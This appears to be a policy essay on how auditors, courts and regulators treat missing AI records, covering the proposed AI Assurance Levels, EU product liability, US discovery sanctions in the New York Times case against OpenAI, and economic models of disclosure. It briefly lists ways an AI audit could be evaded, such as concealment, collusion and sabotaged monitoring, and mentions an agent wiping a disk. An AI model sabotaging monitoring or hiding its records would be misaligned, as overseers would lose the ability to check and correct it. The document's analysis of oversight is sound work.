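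The more convincing research concerns inspections. Some countries refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the Board could inspect. The inspectable firms more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. This is decent evidence that auditors work harder when someone may check on them. Documentation is presumably part of the explanation, because inspectors check by reading working papers. But the firms that the Board could not inspect also had to follow the documentation standard, so a duty to keep records may achieve little if nobody will read them.

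Documentation alone may therefore add paperwork without improving quality, as the commenters predicted. Some evidence also supports cheaper measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed attempt so far to bring this system to AI. Its contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The paper proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the leading AI developers' safety and security claims, and examine each company as a whole instead of a single model.

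Several parts of the proposal come from finance. Auditors would document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it. A body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the credentials of bad auditors, and one of its methods could be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Accountants also distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, depending on how much work supports a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues extend this to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

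| Level | What the auditor works with | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of access to several versions of a system, its reasoning traces, and the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
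| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to models, detailed logs, internal communications and any decision | Collusion among several parties; sabotaged monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, and unannounced visits by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure how sure the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible, but says that with enough investment they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively.

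The level also affects whether an auditor would notice a gap. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts a company's statements without checking them. If the developer that lost the transcripts of 1,000 of its 10,000 agent runs wrote that it had kept complete records, the auditor might never find out otherwise.

An AAL-2 auditor samples the logs. If the auditor picks 50 runs at random from the developer's list and asks for their transcripts, the chance that all 50 exist is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so the auditor would almost certainly discover the loss. But the auditor can't sample runs that the developer left off the list. Only an AAL-3 auditor would routinely compare the list with an account of all the computing power the company had used. That comparison should expose large undisclosed runs but may well miss small ones.

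Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it is better than self-assessment and already feasible. It is a reasonable starting point, but the public may take "audited at AAL-1" to mean much more than it does. A financial auditor who relied this heavily on managers' word would normally have to disclaim an opinion.

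### When a developer refuses access

The proposal recommends that the audit report include a scope section listing what the auditor could not examine and why, including any denial of access. If a company refuses access "without adequate justification", the proposal recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences, with arbitration for disputes. It cites AS 3105 and its international counterpart, ISA 705, as established practice for this second recommendation.

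IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, the South African regulator's edition of the international standard, provides for qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers. An adverse opinion rests on evidence that the auditor obtained, so it is unrelated to an adverse inference despite the similar name. AS 3105 treats restrictions on scope the same way as other missing evidence. The Center for Audit Quality (2020), an American body that represents audit firms, quotes the passage under which these restrictions lead to a qualified opinion unless the auditor decides to disclaim an opinion.

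Financial auditors become more suspicious when managers obstruct them. They may reconsider the risk of fraud, demand more evidence on other points or resign. But if managers hide invoices, auditors don't write in their report that the invoices must have been false.

Suppose a developer refuses to show an auditor the logs of a model that only its own staff use. An auditor following financial auditing practice would report on the public models and state that they have no opinion on the internal one. An auditor drawing an adverse inference would conclude that the internal logs probably contain something damaging. That could be true, but companies with nothing to hide may also refuse to share logs full of trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues try to deal with this by exempting justified refusals, but an arbitrator would then have to decide which refusals are justified, perhaps without seeing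 the logs either.

A better argument for going further than accountants do is that a disclaimer would have less effect on an AI developer. Disclaimers are effective in finance because the SEC won't accept them, but an AI developer that received one could usually release its model the next day, much as the Pentagon keeps operating despite its disclaimers. Until some authority refuses to accept AI audits with missing evidence, an adverse inference may be the only response that has any consequence for the developer. The six AI companies that promised the US government in 2026 to hire outside auditors could settle part of this in their contracts by agreeing beforehand which records the auditor will need and which claims they will give up if they withhold those records.

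## What the law says about missing AI records

An auditor who lacks a record can refuse to give an opinion, but only courts and regulators can make the developer lose a lawsuit or pay a fine. Under most of their rules, a developer faces the most severe consequences if it refuses to hand over a record it still has, and milder ones if it lost the record. It seldom faces any if the record was never made, unless a statute required that record.

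### When a software maker disobeys an order to disclose

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the clearest presumption about withheld records. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A maker can be liable without having been careless, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them.

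Suppose a homeowner buys an AI system in 2027 that controls the charging of a battery in the garage. One night the battery catches fire, and the homeowner is burned. The electricity meter shows that it had been charging at full power for nine hours. The homeowner blames the software, but only its maker has the control logs. The claim would go through five steps:

1. **Plausibility.** The homeowner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The meter readings and a report from the fire service would probably do.
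2. **Order.** The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. That might mean the logs for the week before the fire, but not all of the source code.
3. **Refusal.** The maker objects that the logs would reveal trade secrets. The court offers to restrict who can see them and to close the hearing, but the maker still refuses.
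4. **Presumption.** The court presumes that the software was defective.
5. **Rebuttal.** The maker can try to prove otherwise, for example with laboratory tests showing that the software always cuts the current before the battery overheats.

The presumption's stated purpose is to give defendants an incentive to disclose, so the court can apply it without believing that the logs were incriminating.

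The presumption covers only the defect, so the homeowner must still establish causation. The Directive also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. But when a court has merely presumed a defect, nobody has identified what it is. It could be a charging fault or a bug in the display, and only the first would typically start a fire. The Directive doesn't specify what kind of defect to presume, but a sensible court would probably presume the kind the homeowner alleged, since the maker withheld the logs that would have identified it.

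The result also depends on why the logs are missing:

| What happened to the logs | Rule that could help the homeowner | What the homeowner still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has them and disobeys the order | The court presumes a defect | Damage and causation |
| The product could not record them, although the law required it to | The court presumes a defect | That the law required logging to guard against this kind of harm, plus damage and causation |
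| The maker disclosed them, but they are too complex to prove anything | The court presumes a defect, causation or both | Excessive difficulty, and that whatever the court is to presume is likely |
| The maker deleted them before the claim | National rules on lost evidence, and possibly the rule on excessive difficulty | Whatever those rules require |

The duty to disclose doesn't cover deleted logs, because it applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal. A maker that deletes its logs after a week may therefore be better off than one that keeps them and refuses to share them. The rule on excessive difficulty could reduce this advantage. The homeowner would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but wouldn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. However, that rule applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", and it is unclear how a court would apply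 it if the maker had nothing left to disclose.

The rule for products that can't keep logs comes from the Directive's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles. The rule applies only if some other law requires logging. European law already requires event data recorders in new cars, but for most high-risk AI systems the logging requirement is in the EU's AI Act, and legislators have postponed it. Until that requirement applies, a maker whose AI system keeps no logs often won't have broken any rule.

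### Claims that the Directive does not cover

People can claim compensation under the Directive for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. The Directive doesn't help a company whose files an AI agent deleted, or a person whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Because the rule applied to preservation orders, it would have covered some of the deletions that the product directive misses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

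Hacker (2022) argued that liability for harmful AI systems should depend on their purpose. Truly strict liability would apply to systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars. For credit-scoring models, which unavoidably harm some people by rejecting them, there might be only rebuttable presumptions. Product liability law now includes such presumptions, but people who complain about credit scores mostly have to rely on other laws.

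Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the product directive into national law. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) described this work as pending in May and noted that the Directive doesn't define a failure to disclose. If the battery software's maker hands over half of the logs two months late, French and Italian courts could disagree about whether it had failed to disclose them. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the new presumptions.

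### When a party to an American lawsuit loses records

American federal courts have a specific rule for lost electronic records, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e). It applies if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit it was facing or could anticipate, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. A judge then has two kinds of response:

- If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm.
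- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

The committee that drafted the current rule explained that negligently lost information "may have been favorable to either party". Carelessness destroys helpful and harmful records about equally often, so losing them is only weak evidence of what they contained. Some federal courts, including those in New York, used to allow an adverse inference for negligence, but the appeals court that covers New York confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that even gross negligence is no longer enough.

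The developer in the earlier example is missing 1,000 of its 10,000 transcripts. If a disk failed before anyone expected a lawsuit, the rule doesn't apply. If the developer carelessly wiped them after being sued, the judge might let the jury hear about the loss, or stop the developer from claiming that nothing important is missing from the other 9,000. The judge could tell the jury to presume that the missing transcripts recorded breaches only if the developer wiped them to keep them from the plaintiff.

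The intent requirement protects honest companies, but judges must determine a company's intent, which outsiders can seldom see. A company that wants to get rid of records can adopt a short retention period and cite storage costs. The rule partly addresses this, because a routine deletion schedule is no longer an excuse once a party should expect a lawsuit.

The plaintiff's task is easier if a court has already ordered the records preserved. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(b), a judge may treat disputed facts as established against a party that disobeys an order about evidence, without finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A plaintiff who fears that records will disappear should therefore ask for a preservation order early.

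### The ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft involves both parts of the rule. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. Logs of users' conversations would show how often this happened, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them, including chats users had asked it to delete.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its output logs and asked instead whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't say whether it would. The May 13 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws called for deletion.

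District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the deleted chats are not a random sample, and the remaining ones would understate the amount of copying. That is plausible, but the effect could be small because people also delete chats about their health, jobs and marriages. The inference is also about users' motives, so a court can't use it to decide whether OpenAI meant to deprive the newspapers of evidence. The general duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement.

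The two sides also argued over the size of a sample. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations and eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. The larger sample would shrink the margin of error in estimating how often ChatGPT copies news articles by a factor of only about 2.4, and that difference matters much less than whether the sample is random.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. After Wang ordered it to, the company produced a version in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge called "unusable". It produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

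In July the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the *Times* and the *Daily News*, filed a new motion for sanctions. It made three main allegations:

- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, some of them after the May order, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them.
- It replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. The resulting sample contained too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news online.
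- It told the court that it had no means of searching its logs for the newspapers' articles, although it already had a searchable set of 78 million conversations.

OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and based their sanctions request on practices that are routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI had argued earlier that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample.

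If the allegation about replacements is accurate, the problem is serious because the substitutes had to come from conversations that still existed. The sample would look complete but couldn't represent what OpenAI deleted. It is very unlikely that every replaced conversation contained a copied article, but examining the substitutes can't rule out a smaller bias.

The plaintiffs want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. This would be proportionate, because it removes only the claims that depend on a flawed record. The plaintiffs also want to keep using the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT handles their articles. This is mostly fair, though it sounds one-sided, because a copied article found in the sample is evidence of copying even if the sample is flawed.

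Their other main request goes much further. They want the judge to find, and tell the jury, that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, which would settle one of the central facts of the case. Under Rule 37(e), that finding should require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive the newspapers of the logs, and the drafting committee warned judges not to reach the same result through the milder part of the rule. The plaintiffs therefore also rely on Rule 37(b) and the May order. By their account, OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard, and did nothing. That would be clear disobedience, but it would not show an intent to hide evidence if OpenAI was only avoiding expense. The compressed logs are a further difficulty, because Rule 37(e) covers only lost information and a compressed file still exists.

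Most people with a complaint about an AI system couldn't have pursued the evidence this far. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the *Times* has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators don't have to wait for someone to sue. The EU's AI Act tells companies which records to keep and lets authorities ask for them. In each row below, the maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two figures:

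| Duty | Who has it | When fines can apply | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation on training and testing, and give it to the Commission on request | Providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Answer the Commission's other requests for information and let it evaluate the model | Providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
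| Build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 3% or €15 million |
| Give national authorities correct and complete answers | Any company they ask | Already, where the duties in question apply | 1% or €7.5 million |

These fines are for failing to keep or supply a record. The Commission cannot presume that a model is dangerous just because a document is missing. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, which is usually better than guessing what the missing documents contained.

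The Act is stricter about documentation for high-risk systems. If the documentation is unavailable and the provider doesn't correct this, a national authority can take the system off the market without showing that it is unsafe. This is close to a rule that treats missing documentation as a failure, except that the provider first gets a chance to supply it.

The logging duty doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, although providers of the most capable ones must document and report serious incidents. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a company may have no duty under the Act to log an agent's behaviour in an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

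An authority can also order a company to keep records before they disappear. In January 2026, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to order the social network X to keep its internal documents about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year. Such an order costs a company little compared with a fine, and it makes any later gap in the records much harder to explain as an accident.

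American law allocates the burden mainly through general rules on investigations. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to report on how they test companion chatbots. A court will normally enforce an FTC subpoena unless the company resisting it shows that it is unreasonable. This rule settles only the burden of production. If the FTC later accuses the company of breaking the law, the FTC must still prove the violation.

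California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A developer may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This rule is sensible because outsiders can see where the gaps are, and an investigator can ask for the contents later. The state's attorney general must go to court to collect a penalty, so the state bears the burden of proving a violation. The law explicitly shifts the burden only in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

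New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires disclosure and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would bar developers of advanced AI systems from deploying a system until they took part in a federal testing programme and supplied the information requested. Missing records could then block a release, as they can for a new drug. However, developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would give them the burden of production without the burden of persuasion.

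### Users' privacy and trade secrets

A company that keeps every log indefinitely will have better evidence, but it will reduce the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. European data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. It makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but a company can't keep everything forever in case somebody sues. When OpenAI objected to producing the 20 million conversations, Stein answered that users had given them to OpenAI voluntarily. That is true, but many users had deleted conversations and expected them to be erased.

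The conflict is smaller when a claim concerns how often something happens. A company with 10 billion conversations could randomly select one in a thousand, remove names and other identifying details, and store the resulting 10 million securely. If it made the selection before any deletions, the sample would include chats that users later deleted, and an examiner could check whether those differed from the rest. This is much less intrusive than keeping everything, though users would lose some of the benefit of deleting a sampled chat, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something.

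A sample is little help to an injured person who needs a particular log. The homeowner in the earlier example needs one battery's records, which a sample of one in a thousand is very unlikely to include. For such claims, the maker could keep all logs for a few months and, after that, only those connected with a reported accident. The AI Act's six-month minimum is a reasonable compromise, although some injuries take longer to discover.

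Trade secrets rarely justify withholding a record from everyone. Cen and colleagues compare two American criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. A California court refused in 2015 to let the defence see the program's source code, partly because published articles and patents described the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it.

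The defence in New Jersey could also point to a similar program called FST. An inspection of its code had revealed that it left out some of the DNA data. The documentation didn't disclose this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. FST is good evidence that reading a program's documentation can't always replace reading its code. A court can let a few experts read the code under a confidentiality order, as the EU directive also allows, so the code doesn't have to be made public.

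### Presuming that opaque AI systems malfunction

*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes a rule that would go further than any of these. American courts would presume that an AI system has malfunctioned if it is advanced, opaque, and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining the system's decisions. A person challenging a decision wouldn't have to show that any particular record was missing.

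Suppose an applicant rejected by hiring software suspects that it disadvantages older people. American law allows a claim over such a "disparate impact" even if nobody intended it, but the applicant normally has to identify the practice responsible and show that older people do worse. That may require data on thousands of other applicants. Under the proposal, the applicant would show that the software met the three conditions, and the vendor would then have to produce the data and explain the result. The best argument for the proposal is that the vendor is usually much better able to do this.

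Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* disputes the assumption that algorithms make discrimination harder to prove. They argue that a human manager's reasons are opaque, whereas a researcher can run an algorithm repeatedly and measure its bias under controlled conditions. This is right if the researcher has access to the algorithm, but an applicant with only a rejection email does not. The argument therefore supports a right to test the software at least as much as it undermines the presumption.

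Another objection is that an AI system can cause harm without having malfunctioned. Geistfeld (2026) argues this in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, and says the question should be whether the system was more dangerous than consumers would expect. The argument concerns product liability, but it applies to hiring too, because software that works perfectly will still reject most applicants for a popular job.

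The condition that a system be opaque may also be too easy to meet. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, so good and bad systems would both meet it. Opacity would then be almost no evidence of a malfunction, and courts would have to defend the presumption by its consequences. Those consequences could still be good if vendors kept better records to rebut the presumption. But if no explanation were enough to rebut it, the presumption would become a ban on using such models for important decisions.

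A narrower alternative would start from what the system did. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability for negligence claims about foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The doctrine lets a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects usually cause. It would suit a case in which an agent wiped a customer's disk for no reason, but not one about a rejected job application, which looks the same whether or not the software worked. Hiller and Sewell's presumption would help most in cases like the job application.

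### A three-part test for access to evidence

Cen and colleagues leave the burden of persuasion where it is and try to get the evidence to the person who needs it. Their test has three parts:

1. **Asymmetry.** The court asks whether the challenger can already prove the claim, and whether the challenger could prove it with everything the company has. The test continues only if the answers are no and yes.
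2. **Proportionality.** The court divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk. The benefit is what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access elsewhere, and the risk is the company's expected loss from granting it. This ratio has to be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the problem behind the lawsuit.
3. **Alternatives.** The company can offer something less sensitive, as long as it serves the same purpose and its ratio is no lower. It can also keep the evidence secret and accept an adverse inference.

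Suppose a publisher wants to search a developer's chat logs for its articles. Collecting similar evidence from volunteers would cost the publisher $4 million. The developer estimates a 2% chance of a leak that would cost it $50 million, an expected loss of $1 million, so the ratio of the publisher's savings to the developer's expected loss is 4. The minimum access, running prompts on an old model, would save the publisher $300,000 and expose the developer to an expected loss of $100,000, a ratio of 3. The request to search the logs passes because its ratio is higher. If the chance of a leak were 4%, its ratio would fall to 2 and the request would fail.

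Nobody can measure the chance of a leak that precisely, and the developer knows most about it and has a reason to exaggerate it. The calculation is still useful because the developer would have to give a figure for its risk, which the challenger could then dispute, rather than rely on a general appeal to confidentiality.

The ratio can also favour the wrong kind of access. Training a copy of a large model might cost $100 million, and a challenger who asked for the model's weights could count that saving as the benefit. With an expected loss of $25 million, the ratio is 4. Supervised queries might answer the same question, but if they saved the challenger $50,000 with an expected loss of $20,000, their ratio would be only 2.5. Read literally, the third step would then stop the developer from offering queries instead of the weights. A court could avoid this by asking only whether the alternative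 answers the question with a lower expected loss.

Letting a company accept an adverse inference is attractive because the company can keep a valuable secret by conceding the disputed point. It also means that nobody has to judge whether the company was justified in refusing auditors access.

The test works much worse for records that no longer exist. It measures each side's access at the time of the request, so if the developer has already deleted the logs, the challenger could not prove the claim even with all the developer's remaining records. The test then ends at the first step, and the developer benefits from the deletion. Courts could correct this by measuring what the developer had when its duty to preserve evidence began. The developer would then have to restore the logs, find a substitute or accept the adverse inference.

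## How counting silence as failure changes what developers disclose

A company that can keep a record secret by accepting an adverse inference will weigh the value of secrecy against the harm the inference would do. Developers will make similar calculations under any rule about missing evidence, often long before an evaluator arrives, when they decide what to test and which records to keep. Economists have modelled such choices since around 1980. In the examples below, each system's score is the evaluator's best estimate of its safety, and each developer wants the highest score it can get.

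### Why developers might disclose without a rule

Suppose five developers have tested their systems, and the true scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The evaluator knows that there is one system at each score, but not whose is whose. If nobody publishes a result, the evaluator can only give everyone the average, 3. The developers would then respond in steps:

1. The developers with a 5 and a 4 publish, because their results beat 3.
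2. The silent developers now have a 1, a 2 and a 3, so silence earns an average of 2. The developer with a 3 publishes.
3. Silence now earns 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer with a 1 is left. The evaluator can work out its score whether or not it publishes.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that it also applies to vague statements. If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who reads that an agent refused "at least 90%" of harmful requests should assume it refused 90%.

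In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, and gave a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. The regulator adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the firm withholds only very unfavourable information, so the firm does best by disclosing everything, even without a penalty for withholding. The regulator's assumption is also correct, because only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

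This requires disclosure to be free and truthful, and the evaluator to know that every developer has the evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that the last assumption is strong, because the buyer in the model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". At least one of these assumptions must fail for AI. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 of 30 AI agents disclosed no internal safety results.

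### When some developers have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would cost their firms nothing to release. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* attributes to Dye and to Jung and Kwon a model in which some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones.

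Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer has a probability p of holding a record that shows its system's quality. The rest lost theirs by accident, whatever the quality was. Developers whose records show a quality below some cutoff x stay silent. The silent developers are therefore a mixture of two groups:

- a share 1 − p with no record, whose average quality is 1/2;
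- a share p × x that are hiding a record, whose average quality is x/2.

The evaluator gives every silent developer the average of the mixture. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing, which earns x, and staying silent, so

x = [(1 − p)/2 + p × x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × x]

Multiplying out gives p × x² + 2(1 − p) × x − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

x = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p

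| Chance of holding a record (p) | Cutoff, and score for silence (x) | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Better record-keeping makes silence more informative, as it did for the company with good backups. When 99% of developers have a record, nine out of ten silent ones are hiding something, so a developer gains little by staying silent. A regulator can therefore increase disclosure by making logging more reliable, even if it never punishes silence.

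The improvement hurts the few developers that still lose records by accident. Their systems have an average quality of 0.5 in every row, but they score only 0.09 when losses are rarest. Letting developers prove that a loss was accidental helps those that can, and it also affects what others disclose. If 10% of developers lose records by accident and half of them can prove it, p among the remaining developers rises to about 95%. The cutoff then falls from 0.24 to 0.19, so some developers that were hiding records now publish them.

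Developers sometimes reveal that they had a record all along. In the abstract of Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors learn bad news on their own, and managers then release information showing that it is not as bad as feared. The managers must have been withholding that information. An AI evaluator should be suspicious if a developer reports that a log is lost, then produces it the week after a newspaper publishes something worse than the log shows.

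### What a penalty for silence adds

An absence-as-failure rule scores silence as 0, whatever the evaluator believes. When p is 90%, every developer that holds a record now publishes it, since even a poor result beats 0. The share of silent developers falls from 32% to 10%.

The evaluator knows that none of the developers who remain silent are hiding bad records. Their systems have an average quality of 0.5, but the evaluator still has to score them at 0. If developers expect it to make exceptions, those with bad records will go back to hiding them. The rule therefore has to be a firm commitment, and the regulator can defend it only by its effect on everyone else.

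An alternative is to penalize only developers caught withholding a record. Dye (2013) assumes that firms with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the costs and benefits of complying, including the size of the damages and the chance of detection. In the example, if every other developer with a record publishes it, silence earns 0.5, so the developer with the worst record gains half a point by hiding it. The expected penalty must be at least that large to deter hiding. If investigators catch a quarter of those who hide records, the penalty must be at least 2 points, twice the whole scale. This approach has the considerable advantage of not penalizing developers with innocent gaps, but an investigator has to prove that the record existed.

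### When disclosure is costly

Publishing a record can reveal trade secrets, help people misuse a system or invite lawsuits. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. The index suggests that companies readily publish capability results because these help sell the model, while reporting risks could increase their liability.

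In a model that Smith credits to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, everyone holds a record but disclosure has a fixed cost, c. A developer at the cutoff T gets T − c if it publishes and T/2, the average quality of the silent developers, if it doesn't. It does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2 and the cutoff is 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1 points, the worst 20% of developers stay silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

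Disclosure costs and innocent gaps together raise the cutoff more than either does alone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines them. With p at 90% and a cost of 0.1, it gives a cutoff of about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the gaps alone and 0.20 for the cost alone.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat a penalty for silence as a negative cost of disclosure. If everyone holds a record, a penalty equal to the cost is enough to make everyone publish. If 10% of developers have innocent gaps, the penalty has to be much larger. The developer with the worst possible record gets −0.1 by publishing and 0.5 minus the penalty by staying silent, so the penalty must reach 0.6, and it also applies to every developer with an innocent gap.

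Lowering the cost of disclosure is a gentler way to reduce silence because it punishes no one. If everyone holds a record, halving the cost from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the silent share from 20% to 10%. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly suggested that safe harbours, which protect those who report a risk from legal consequences, could encourage disclosure. They thought that people may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Such protection should probably cover the act of reporting but not liability for the harm itself, or a developer could escape a claim by reporting the risk early.

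The evaluator rarely knows what disclosure would cost a particular developer. In the main model of Bertomeu and colleagues, only the firm knows its disclosure cost, so a silent firm may have a bad result or an unusually valuable secret. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found strong support for disclosure costs that vary and are hidden from investors. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which simpler models would rule out.

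They also show that a cost to disclosing doesn't always prevent full disclosure. If a few systems could be catastrophically bad, the average quality of silent developers' systems can fall so low that even a developer with a poor result discloses it to distinguish itself from them. This could apply to frontier AI, but only if evaluators treat silence as a sign of possible catastrophe.

Adding another source of evidence may not help either. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when disclosure is costly, one party may reveal less because another is revealing more, which can leave the decision-maker worse off with more informants. For example, a developer might leave an expensive disclosure to the company that deploys its model, while that company leaves it to the developer.

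### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The discussion so far has assumed that developers already have their test results. A developer can also avoid bad news by not running the test. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) is an early study of that choice.

Suppose a test costs the equivalent of 0.05 points, and a developer doesn't know how its system would score. Systems still range evenly from 0 to 1, so the expected score is 0.5. If the law requires developers to disclose every result and they obey, silence can only mean that a developer ran no test, so the evaluator gives a silent developer the average score of 0.5. A developer that tests can expect only 0.45 after subtracting the cost of the test. No developer tests, so the duty to disclose leaves the evaluator with no results.

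Without that duty, the developer could test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and otherwise stay silent. If the evaluator still scored silence at 0.5, the developer would average 0.625. That is 0.125 more than it would get without testing, and testing costs only 0.05. Developers therefore test, and once the evaluator expects this, it lowers the score it gives silence. The results then unravel as they did for the five developers.

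| Rule | Score for silence | Expected score from testing, after its cost | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | 0, once the evaluator expects everyone to test | 0.45 | Yes |
| The developer must disclose any result it has | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
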